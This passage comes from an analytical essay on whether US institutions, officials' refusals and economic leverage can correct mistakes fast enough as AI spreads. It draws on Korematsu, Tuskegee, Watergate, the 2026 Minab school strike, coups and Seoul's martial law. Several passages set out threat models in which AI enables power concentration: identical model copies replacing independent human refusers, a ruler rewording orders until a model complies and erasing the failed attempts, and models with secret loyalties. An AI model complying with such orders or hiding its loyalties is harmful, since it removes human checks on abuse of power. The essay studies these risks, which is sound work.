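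Almost every institution failed Japanese Americans. President Roosevelt authorised the army to remove about 120,000 people from the West Coast, two-thirds of them citizens, and Congress made it a crime to disobey the army's orders. Most West Coast newspapers approved. A naval intelligence officer had advised that the government could deal with any dangerous people individually, but his superiors didn't act on this.

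In *Korematsu v. United States* (December 1944) the Supreme Court upheld, by 6 to 3, Fred Korematsu's conviction for refusing to leave his home area. Government lawyers knew that other agencies had contradicted the army's claims about Japanese American spying, but didn't tell the justices. On the same day, in another case, the Court ruled that the government couldn't detain a citizen it admitted was loyal. But the army had announced a day earlier that it would end the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The secretary of war had told the cabinet in May that no military reason for the exclusion remained, and Roosevelt had waited until after the November election to end it.

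A federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction for defying the wartime removal of Japanese Americans in 1983, after researchers found evidence the government had hidden from the Supreme Court. In 1988, Congress approved $20,000 for each surviving internee. The Supreme Court repudiated *Korematsu* in 2018, in a ruling that upheld President Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries.

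In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service watched 399 Black men with syphilis in Alabama to see what the disease would do to them. It didn't tell them what they had, and it kept treatment from them after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s. Doctors outside the service could have noticed, because the researchers had published their results in medical journals since the 1930s. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, complained in 1966. A panel of experts reviewed the study in 1969 and let it continue. Buxtun eventually went to the press, and the Associated Press published the story in July 1972. The study ended within four months. By then, at least 28 of the men had died of syphilis.

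Watergate began when people working for Nixon's re-election campaign organised a burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters. In October 1972 a House committee voted 20 to 15 against issuing subpoenas, and a month later voters re-elected Nixon in 49 states. Reporters, a trial judge and a Senate committee kept pursuing the case. In July 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Nixon to hand over his tapes. He obeyed, and resigned 16 days after the ruling.

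Who the victims were surely explains part of the difference between 26 months and 40 years. Watergate's victims were Democrats, whose party controlled both chambers of Congress at the time. The men in Alabama were poor, didn't know they were being wronged, and lived in a state that kept most Black citizens from voting until 1965.

Supporters of the self-correction argument can point out that the Sedition Act attacked the press and Watergate attacked an election, both of which are means of correcting mistakes. Such attacks are the mistakes most likely to become permanent, and Americans reversed these two in under three years. But another attack of this kind lasted 75 years, and federalism protected it for most of that time. In 1890, Southern states began writing constitutions to stop Black citizens from voting. The Supreme Court declined to help in 1903, and Congress passed an effective law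 only in 1965.

### The mistakes nobody found

Any list of corrected mistakes leaves out the ones that nobody exposed. If Buxtun had given up after 1969, the Tuskegee study might have ended quietly when the last man died, and it would be missing from the table.

Between 1946 and 1948, US Public Health Service researchers deliberately exposed more than 1,300 people in Guatemala, including prisoners and psychiatric patients, to syphilis and other sexually transmitted diseases. Hardly anyone outside the project knew until a historian, Susan Reverby, came across the records in one researcher's old papers. The American government apologised in 2010, about 62 years after the experiments ended. Someone listing American medical scandals in 2000 would have had no way to include these experiments.

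The list also underrepresents mistakes that officials fix within a week, because those rarely become famous. So we can't use the four cases to estimate how long an American correction takes on average. They do show that the lag can be short when a wrong is public and the victims have powerful friends. But they provide almost no evidence about how often the government makes serious mistakes that never come to light. With AI, those mistakes are the most worrying, including a model's secret loyalty.

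### Correction lag and time to lock-in

Correcting a mistake prevents permanent loss only if the correction comes before the mistake becomes irreversible. If a mistake becomes irreversible in one year, a correction that takes two years comes too late, however well the institutions work.

None of the four mistakes came close to this limit for the country as a whole, but correction came too late for the people who died. Institutions could fail for years and still recover because neither the camps nor the experiment made recovery impossible.

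AI could make it matter how long voters need to change the House of Representatives. Americans elect the House every two years, and new members take their seats about two months later. If a mistake is equally likely to come to light at any point in this cycle, voters need between 2 and 26 months to change the House, and 14 months on average. The new members then have to pass a law.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August (the August figure is reported in Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If the share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would be about 47% in January 2027, when the House members elected in November 2026 take their seats, and would reach 100% around February 2028. Voters who became alarmed only after the 2026 election couldn't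 change the House until January 2029, almost a year later.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The last tasks may be the hardest to hand over, and at half the pace the share would be about 86% in January 2029.

The figure also measures how fast one company's work is changing, not whether anyone can reverse the change. Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models, and its staff still supervised the work. If the company decided it had given Claude too much responsibility, people could take over the research again. They would work more slowly, but nothing would be lost for good. Even a share of 100% wouldn't be lock-in, which would require something like an AI that controlled the police and that nobody could switch off. Lock-in could also happen while the share was low, if a president filled the armed forces with loyal AI systems that people had designed.

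The share also doesn't show how much faster research is going. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. At less than double speed, a two-year term in Congress covers less than four years of research at the old rate. Elections are probably frequent enough to correct mistakes at that pace, though not at the tenfold pace that some researchers think possible.

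As AI does more of a laboratory's research, mistakes will probably become harder to detect. Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study from colleagues, but fewer employees at the laboratory will know enough about any one project to see that something is wrong with it.

### Faster institutions or slower AI

American institutions sometimes act within days or weeks rather than years. In March 1933 Congress passed an emergency banking law in a single day, and in 2008 it approved a $700 billion rescue of the financial system 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers go on publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, 17 days after the first article. If AI caused an obvious disaster, Congress and the courts could presumably move as fast.

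But emergencies also speed up mistakes. Seventy-four days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt signed the order that led to the camps. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and one section became the legal basis for the telephone records programme, which lasted until 2015. In both cases the government took years to undo a mistake it had made within weeks. Institutions hurry only when most people agree there is an emergency, and a gradual loss of control over AI might never produce that agreement.

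Rose Hadshar doubts that institutions would keep pace with AI. Qureshi, her interviewer, raised the possibility that even an extreme concentration of power might not last, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both fell. But it took foreign armies to remove the Nazis, and the Soviet Union lasted almost 70 years, so neither example offers much hope that the United States will correct itself.

The other way to meet the condition is to give institutions more time. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic thinks the world should be able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI so that society and safety research can catch up. The company wants a pause that others can verify, since a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind.

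If China didn't join a pause, the United States could pause only for about as long as its lead lasted. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. If mistakes come to light at random points in the electoral cycle, a 24-month pause would give voters time to change the House in about 92% of cases, and a 12-month pause in about 42%. A longer lead would therefore help, provided the government used it to slow down. But someone would first have to notice the danger and persuade those in power to pause, which would also take time.

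### People who can't vote in America

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States. In a US-led transition, American decisions about AI would affect most of them, but they can't vote in American elections and have few rights in American courts.

American corrections have often left out foreigners. During the Second World War the United States also held more than 2,000 people of Japanese descent brought from Latin America, mostly Peru. The 1988 law that compensated interned Japanese Americans excluded most of them because they hadn't been American citizens or legal residents. They had to sue, and in 1998 the government offered them $5,000 each, a quarter of what it had paid interned Japanese Americans. Survivors of the Tuskegee study won a settlement two years after the press exposed it. But when Guatemalans sued over American medical experiments in their country, a federal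 judge dismissed the case in 2012 because the law that lets people sue the American government doesn't cover injuries in other countries.

Snowden's leaks exposed the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records and the surveillance of foreigners. Congress ended the bulk collection, but in 2018 and 2024 it renewed the law that allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad.

Europeans did get some protection from American surveillance. In 2015 and 2020, the European Union's top court struck down agreements that let American companies transfer Europeans' data to the United States, because it thought American surveillance law protected Europeans too little. In 2022, President Biden created a special court to review foreigners' complaints. American institutions responded because the European Union, unlike Guatemala, is a large enough trading partner to hurt American companies.

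The best evidence that American courts can help foreigners is *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008). Lakhdar Boumediene, an Algerian living in Bosnia, was one of six men Bosnian police arrested in 2001 on suspicion of plotting to attack the American embassy. Bosnia's supreme court ordered their release for lack of evidence, but the authorities handed them to American forces, who took them to the naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that prisoners there could ask a federal judge to review their detention. Congress passed laws in 2005 and 2006 to prevent this. In June 2008 the Court struck down the second law's ban by 5 to 4, holding that the Constitution gave the prisoners this right even though they were foreigners held outside the country. That autumn a judge examined the evidence and ordered the release of Boumediene and four of the others. Boumediene left for France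 in May 2009, more than seven years after he arrived at Guantánamo.

The Court overruled a president and Congress, in wartime, for the benefit of people few American voters cared about. But it relied heavily on the United States' complete control over Guantánamo. In 2010 an appeals court refused to extend the ruling to foreigners held at an American base in Afghanistan, so the government could still keep some prisoners' cases from being heard by a judge through its choice of where to hold them.

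Victims of air strikes have fewer rights than prisoners. In 2017 the same appeals court dismissed a lawsuit over a drone strike that killed two men in Yemen, one of whom had preached against al-Qaeda. It held that judges can't second-guess a decision to launch such a strike. One of the judges, Janice Rogers Brown, agreed that precedent required this result but called Congress's oversight of the strikes a joke.

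### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182, most of them children.

The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard base, on land that had once been part of it. According to press reports cited in a letter from 25 Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the note in a system that wasn't connected to the database used to choose targets. Sources told CNN's Cohen that commanders also ignored warnings that their intelligence on targets was badly out of date, for the sake of speed (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

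AI's role is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that senior officials said they had relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven also uses Claude to scan and summarise documents.

But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and others who blamed human analysts and an old target list. On this account, AI might have found the school by comparing recent satellite images with earlier ones, or simply by searching the internet. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), later press reports blamed over-reliance on AI, along with old intelligence and ignored warnings.

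The errors that sources have described in detail were human, and no published evidence shows that an AI system picked out the school by itself. But AI may have made those errors more likely to kill people. With Maven's help, the military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to check each one.

The military detected the mistake within a week, when a preliminary review indicated that the United States was responsible. But commanders never ordered the fuller intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. Cohen's sources thought senior leaders feared another embarrassment, because an earlier review of this kind had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. A US official said instead that a separate, independent investigation had replaced the review.

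Investigators submitted a report in April, but the military command responsible for the war held on to it. The command also shared what the investigators had learned in interviews with only a handful of officers, so other commanders still bombing Iran couldn't use it to avoid similar mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of a decision afterwards, whether a person or a machine made it.

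Reporters and members of Congress tried to force the release of the findings. A draft Senate defence bill in June would have restricted three-quarters of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he released details of the strike, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026). The 25 senators asked for the full report by 20 July. In September, experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime, and the White House dismissed their work, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The experts' report isn't legally binding.

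The Pentagon moved faster after an American warship, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing 290 people. It published its findings less than seven weeks later, though without revealing that the ship had been in Iranian waters. In 1996, after Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million.

In October 2026 Hegseth's advisers told staff that the Minab report, which had been almost finished for months, wouldn't be published until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Trump and Vice President Vance have since acknowledged that the war probably contributed to Republican losses in those elections, so American voters may yet restrain the policy that led to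 the strike. But they voted without seeing the official findings, which the Pentagon still hadn't released by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

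## Whether refusals by officials and soldiers restrain rulers

Pentagon staff followed instructions to hold back the Minab report, though some people who knew about it talked to reporters. Those who count on rulers' need for human cooperation as a check expect far more refusals if an order is much worse, such as sending troops to stop Congress from meeting. Refusals have helped stop rulers at several dangerous moments, but they are less dependable than a simple calculation suggests.

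### One refusal in a hundred

Suppose an order needs *n* people, each of them refuses independently with probability *p*, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that the order goes through is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, an order that needs 500 people goes through about 0.7% of the time, and an order that needs only 20 goes through 82% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what *p* is. In this model, if AI lets a ruler manage with fewer helpers, an order is more likely to go through even if the remaining helpers are no more obedient than before.

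The formula treats everyone as indispensable, which is seldom true. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion of almost 500 told his men they were going to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish town. He offered to excuse men who didn't feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. According to the formula, that many unwilling men left the battalion practically no chance of carrying out the order, but it shot about 1,500 people that day. More men dropped out once the killing began, but the historian Christopher Browning estimated in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that at least 80% of those assigned to shoot kept going.

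Rulers can also replace people who refuse. If each of the 500 posts has one stand-in, who is just as likely to obey, the chance that the order goes through rises from 0.7% to 95%. In February 2025 the Justice Department told Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Sassoon resigned, and so did several other prosecutors, but by the next day the department had found lawyers to sign the request. The judge eventually dismissed the charges permanently, so that the government couldn't pressure Adams by threatening to bring them again.

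On the other hand, refusals spread. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they thought were electric shocks, and 26 of 40 went to the maximum of 450 volts. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, only 4 of 40 went that far. But when somebody else gave the shocks and the volunteer had only a supporting task, 37 of 40 continued to the end. Some volunteers suspected that the shocks were fake, so the exact numbers don't mean much. Still, most people who help a government do something wrong also have supporting tasks, such as driving a bus or keeping a database running.

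If copies of one AI model fill 500 posts and all respond to an order the same way, there is only one chance of a refusal, not 500. If the model has a 1% chance of refusing, the order goes through 99% of the time. Equally, a model that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them in all 500 posts. But a ruler could reword an order until the model accepted it, then delete the record of the failed attempts. A president who tried this on a series of generals would create a new witness each time.

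### When soldiers stop obeying

Most of the statistical evidence comes from research on uprisings. Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Among 94 nonviolent campaigns, defections by security forces, meaning large-scale refusals to carry out orders, multiplied the odds of success rather than failure by about 46.

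It is hard to know how much of this the defections caused, because soldiers may also abandon a government that is already falling. Stephan and Chenoweth didn't record the order of events within a campaign, and they acknowledge that their design can't establish causation. Defections also weren't essential, since they occurred in only 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. In many of the European revolutions of 1989, the people who changed sides may have been civilian officials.

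Other researchers have challenged the best-known finding, that nonviolence works better than violence. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the statistical models from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book. On average, adding one failed nonviolent campaign overturned the main result, and such campaigns are easy to miss because governments often crush them before they attract international attention. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found that the book had misreported some results, though they don't conclude that nonviolence backfires.

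These criticisms do less to weaken the finding about defections. If the missing campaigns failed because soldiers obeyed orders to crush them, including them would strengthen the link between defection and success.

Refusals also seem to be getting rarer, which is a bigger problem for anyone relying on them today. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that 65% of civil resistance movements succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% have since 2010. Erica Chenoweth attributes this partly to movements relying too much on street protests, but considers the decline in defections, especially by security forces, even more significant. In Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on a crowd, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in it. Governments have since trained their forces to resist such feelings and purged officers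 whose loyalty they doubt.

Some rulers have brought in foreign troops. Bahrain's protesters mobilised more than 3.5% of the population, a level at which movements had almost always won, but they lost after Saudi Arabia sent troops to help the government. Those troops were less likely than Bahraini soldiers to have relatives in the crowd, and robots would have none.

### Backing the likely winner

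The formula also assumes that people consult only their own consciences. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what they expect the others to do. According to Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, officers in Ghana told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side and to keep their soldiers alive. That is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won.

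Plotters can also lose because they expect refusals. In Moscow in 1991, hardliners who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But they became convinced that their troops wouldn't obey and called off an attack on the parliament building at the last moment.

Soldiers who refuse to take part in a coup don't necessarily stop it. On AXRP, Tom Davidson drew on Singh's work to argue that a force could seize power with only 10% of the military secretly loyal to it if the other 90% did nothing in the confusion. A president might therefore need to automate only a small part of the army. An AI that shut down when it wasn't sure who was in charge would do little to stop the forces still carrying out the coup.

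Singh's theory probably gives too little weight to what soldiers believe. Seven of his eight case studies come from Ghana, as Orbach points out. In Tokyo in 1936, senior officers who might have joined a revolt turned against it once the emperor ordered them to put it down. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a television station, but President Erdoğan spoke to the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. An American officer's oath to the Constitution may work a bit like the emperor's order. Even an officer who cares only about being on the winning side has reason to keep the oath if other officers take it seriously.

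### Seoul, December 2024

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government. His decree banned the Assembly from meeting. But the constitution allows a majority of the Assembly's 300 members to demand an end to martial law, and requires the president to comply. Yoon's opponents therefore had to get at least 151 members into the chamber before soldiers could stop them.

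The police blocked the entrances to the National Assembly. Yoon phoned their chief six times, according to the Constitutional Court's ruling in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025). Some members climbed over the walls, and others never got in. The leader of Yoon's party told its lawmakers to go to the Assembly, while its floor leader told them to go to party headquarters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Political Turmoil in Korea on the 11th*.

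Yoon sent some of the country's best special forces. They landed by helicopter and broke windows to get into the main building. Yoon ordered their commanders to break down the doors and drag out the people inside.

Several officers stalled. A colonel at the command responsible for the airspace over central Seoul repeatedly declined to clear the helicopters because nobody would explain what the flight was for, which delayed them by about 40 minutes. Another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, later testified that his commander had ordered him to remove lawmakers, and that he himself had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge towards the Assembly. Soldiers at the building hesitated when citizens blocked their way with bare hands, according to The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*. At about 1 a.m., 190 members, 18 of them from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to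 end martial law. The soldiers began to leave, and Yoon gave in before dawn.

Some experts give institutions most of the credit for ending martial law in South Korea. Delury (2025), in *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea*, credits the separation of powers. Won, in *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea*, points to the Assembly's power to demand an end to martial law, a power South Koreans put into their constitution in 1987. But the Constitutional Court, which unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025, said the Assembly could vote quickly only because the public resisted and soldiers and police were passive in carrying out their duties.

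The officers' stalling and the lawmakers' vote probably depended on each other. The stalling gave the lawmakers time, and the vote gave every soldier a lawful reason to go home and a strong sign of who would win. If the Assembly had needed to file a lawsuit instead, the soldiers would have had to keep hesitating for weeks.

Many people obeyed that night. Besides the police at the gates, soldiers raided the election commission without a warrant and took its staff's phones. The prime minister and other ministers didn't countersign the declaration, but Yoon went ahead anyway. JURIST's *Former South Korea PM sentenced to 23 years* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a court sentenced the prime minister to 23 years in prison for his part in it, eight more than prosecutors had requested. Michigan Public's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026)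 reports that Yoon received a life sentence for rebellion a month later.

South Koreans had put earlier coup leaders in prison too, and the paratroopers at the Assembly had grown up with films and novels about that period. So an officer in Seoul had good reason to think that obeying Yoon might be more dangerous than stalling.

### After the 2020 election

The American test came four years earlier and mostly involved civilians. Joe Biden beat Donald Trump by 306 electoral votes to 232. Trump needed to overturn the results in at least three of the states he disputed, because no two had enough electoral votes to change the outcome. Each state had its own officials and rules.

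Many of those officials were Republicans, and several refused to help. On 2 January 2021 Trump phoned Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, and asked him to "find 11,780 votes", one more than Biden's margin there. Raffensperger refused. In Michigan, a four-member board had to certify the result, which required a vote from at least one of its two Republicans. One abstained, and the other, Aaron Van Langevelde, voted to certify. In Arizona, House speaker Rusty Bowers turned down requests to have the legislature replace Biden's electors.

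At the Justice Department, one official's refusal spread to others. Jeffrey Clark, an official there, drafted a letter that falsely told Georgia's leaders the department had significant concerns about their election. The acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, wouldn't sign it, so Trump considered giving Clark his job. At a meeting in the Oval Office on 3 January 2021, the department's other leaders told Trump that they would resign if he did, and that hundreds might follow. Trump backed down. He had 17 days left in office and no time to rebuild the department, whereas he had almost a full term left when Sassoon and her colleagues resigned four years later.

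On 6 January 2021, Vice President Mike Pence refused to reject electoral votes or delay the count he was presiding over, even after a mob broke into the Capitol. In this case, restraint depended almost entirely on one official.

Courts deserve much of the credit for restraining Trump in the states. Judges rejected almost all of the more than 60 lawsuits he and his allies filed, and a court would probably have overturned a false total if Raffensperger had announced one. But courts could not have ruled in time during the Oval Office meeting or the count on 6 January, so the refusals mattered more there. Soldiers never had to decide whether to refuse. In December Trump's allies drafted an order for the defence secretary to seize voting machines, but Trump didn't sign it.

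Many people were willing to help Trump. In seven states, 84 people signed certificates presenting themselves as his electors. Hours after the January 6 riot, 147 Republicans in Congress voted to reject at least one state's results.

Americans who refused have also fared worse since then than South Koreans who refused might expect to. Michigan Republicans replaced Van Langevelde on the board, and Bowers lost his next primary. In November 2025 Trump pardoned Clark and dozens of others who had tried to overturn the result. His second vice president, JD Vance, said in 2024 that he would have asked states for alternative slates of electors. Anyone who gets a similar request in future will know all this, so *p* may be lower next time. But Congress made the outcome depend less on one person's conscience in 2022, when it specified in law that the vice president has no power to decide disputes over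 electoral votes.

### Refusing lawful orders

Officials and soldiers can refuse good orders as easily as bad ones. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, although a federal court had ordered the school to admit them. President Eisenhower put the Guard under federal control and sent in paratroopers, who escorted the students to class. He was able to enforce the court's order because the soldiers obeyed him, whatever they thought about segregation.

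Officials have also frustrated presidents who were acting within their powers. Trump ordered American troops out of Syria in his first term and later agreed to leave a small force there. His envoy, Jim Jeffrey, said in 2020 that officials had played "shell games" to hide the number of remaining soldiers from their leaders. Jeffrey may have been right about Syria, but voters can't hold a president responsible for a policy that officials secretly undo.

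Election officials can abuse the same power that Van Langevelde used well. In June 2022 the commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary election because they distrusted the voting machines, though they had no evidence of a problem. The state's supreme court ordered them to certify it, and two of the three complied. Refusals help a country correct its mistakes only if the people refusing are better judges of the law than the people giving the orders, or if a court can quickly settle who is right.

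### Work that still needed people in late 2026

By late 2026 AI did some of the analysis for American military and police operations but very little of the physical work. Maven helped officers choose targets in Iran far faster than before, but people still planned the strikes, armed the aircraft and flew most of them. In 2023 the Pentagon set out to field thousands of autonomous drones and other vehicles within two years, but it fielded only hundreds. Its rules required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase open to wide interpretation.

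Ukraine had gone further in using robots to fight because it was short of soldiers. In July 2025 one of its brigades said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. But people steered the machines from a distance, and others repaired and loaded them. Fighting across a front line is also easier to automate than controlling a city, where most of the people in the way are unarmed and a government usually wants to arrest rather than kill them. No country was known to have robots that could have cleared the corridors of South Korea's National Assembly.

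To deport many more people, the Trump administration hired more staff. Immigration and Customs Enforcement grew from about 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000 in roughly a year, according to the Department of Homeland Security's announcement in January 2026. Officers used software to find people and recognise their faces, but officers still had to arrest them, guards had to hold them and pilots had to fly them out. All of these workers could refuse, though an agency that hires 12,000 people for a controversial task will tend to attract those who approve of it.

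Office work is easier to automate, and ordinary software had concentrated a lot of power before AI agents arrived. The Treasury's payment systems send out more than $5 trillion a year. In January 2025 David Lebryk, the department's most senior career official, resisted giving Elon Musk's cost-cutting team access to them. The department put him on leave, he retired, and the team had access within days. About a week later a federal judge restricted it. Without software, a president who wanted to cut off payments would have needed thousands of clerks, but in this case the obstacle was one official, who was easy to replace.

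At the start of 2026, the government had about 2 million civilian employees and 1.3 million people on active military duty. It still needed people to sign court filings, run prisons, maintain weapons and keep the computers working. AI was first reducing the need for people who read files, compare records and draft reports. Desk workers like Edward Snowden can rarely stop an operation physically, but they are often the first to learn that something is wrong. If an operation that used to take 500 people needs only 20 because AI does the desk work, its chance of going ahead rises from 0.7% to 82% under the simple formula, even if no robots replace soldiers.

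## Whether governments answer to people whose work they do not need

Most Americans will never have the chance to refuse a president's order, because they don't work for the government. Their leverage is economic, and *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that they will lose it once AI can replace them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, describes an extreme version of this loss, in which a country's output, inventions and military strength no longer depend on its population. Its elite would then have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs. Carvalho considers this outcome catastrophic but unlikely.

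No government has ever stopped needing its people's work entirely. But some governments have lived on oil instead of taxes, rich countries have stopped needing huge armies, and machines have replaced workers whom powerful people once depended on. In each case people lost part of their economic leverage, though never all of it at once.

### Why elites gave poorer people the vote

In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, most Western elites extended the vote to poorer people, who then voted to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution.

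In their model, a poor majority can overthrow a rich elite whenever it tries, but a revolution destroys wealth. In quiet years it would destroy everything, so nobody revolts. In dangerous years, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war, it would destroy much less, and the poor would gain by revolting. The rich can try to buy them off by taxing themselves and handing out the money, but everyone knows the payments will stop when the danger passes. Extending the vote solves this problem because the poor majority will then set the taxes itself, in quiet years as well as dangerous ones.

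Suppose the highest tax that the rich can bear is worth $100 a year to a poor family, and the family values each year's payment at 90% of the previous year's. Democracy, which brings the payment every year, is worth $1,000 to the family. If one year in five is dangerous, a promise made in a dangerous year to pay only in such years is worth $280. If a revolution would be worth $500, the family will reject the promise, and the rich have to share power. But if four years in five are dangerous, the promise is worth $820, so the rich can keep power by paying.

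People who pose a constant threat can therefore win money without winning the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party. Germans got public health insurance and pensions in the 1880s, but full democracy only after the First World War. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the formal proposition behind this result, so the general logic is safer to rely on than the exact cut-off.

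Acemoglu and Robinson's best historical case is Britain. Riots in Hyde Park in July 1866 came shortly before the Reform Act of 1867, which made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency. They also quote Earl Grey, the prime minister behind an earlier reform, as wanting that reform to prevent "revolution". But Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, shows from the full speech that Grey probably meant a drastic change to the electoral system, not an uprising. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves think that changing values did more than fear to win British women the vote.

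The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which gave both men a Nobel prize, reviews later tests. A study of Europe from 1820 to 1938 found that countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events abroad. Another found conflict between rich and poor in just over half of about 60 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000. So the threat of revolt often matters, but many countries became democratic for other reasons.

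The United States may be one of them. Acemoglu and Robinson call the American evidence "more mixed", and most white men there could vote by the 1850s without having come close to a revolution. The economic historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff have argued that new western states, which were short of people, offered the vote partly to attract settlers. On that account, settlers had economic leverage too, but of a much gentler kind.

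### If the threat of revolt fades

If revolt becomes hopeless before the poor can vote, the rich in the model never share power. If it becomes hopeless afterwards, the model can't be used to predict what happens, because Acemoglu and Robinson assumed that nobody can take the vote back. They reasoned that excluding people is difficult once political parties have formed. The Academy adds that unions and other organisations have a stake in defending democracy, and that voters have more control over the army than a dictator's subjects do. It points out that all 27 countries that one dataset counts as democracies in 1920 were also democracies in 2020, but this comparison leaves out the years in between, when Germany was a dictatorship under Hitler.

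In Acemoglu and Robinson's later work, the elite can stage coups or pay to repress everyone else, and they weigh the cost of repression against the cost of giving way. A robot police force would make repression cheaper. Extreme inequality would also give ordinary people more to gain from a revolt, so AI could make them angrier but less able to act on it.

Losing a job wouldn't by itself weaken the leverage this model describes, because unemployed people can still riot and have more time to do so. If AI replaced office workers but not police officers, the threat of revolt would remain mostly intact.

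### What a strike is worth

People can also force concessions by stopping work. Suppose labour produces 60% of a country's output, and machines, land and other property produce the rest. If a tenth of the workers stop, output falls by about 6%. The people in charge would save money by conceding a reform that costs them 3% of output, as long as they expect the strike to go on until they do. If AI cuts labour's share to 10%, the same strike reduces output by only 1%, and refusing becomes cheaper than conceding. About 30% of workers would then have to strike, instead of 5%, for the loss to match the cost of the reform.

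This treats every striker as an average worker, but people at a bottleneck can have far more power than their pay suggests. On 25 January 2019, about ten air traffic controllers at two East Coast centres didn't come to work during a government shutdown that had left them unpaid for weeks. Flights into New York's LaGuardia airport stopped for a while, and later that day President Trump agreed to reopen the government.

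Controlling a bottleneck doesn't help people whom the government can replace. When air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and nonstriking controllers soon had most flights running again.

People who maintain power stations and chip factories, and residents who can block a data centre, might become extremely powerful while AI is taking over other work. But employers have the most reason to automate the jobs in which a strike would hurt them. About 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. They won a 62% pay rise over six years, and later some limits on automation. They could insist on those limits only because the ports still needed them. Workers who are still needed may also bargain for themselves and not for everyone else who has lost leverage.

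### Governments that live on oil

Oil is the closest historical parallel to AI because it can bring in a lot of money while employing few people. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with large oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, even outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports, which take many more workers to produce, did not.

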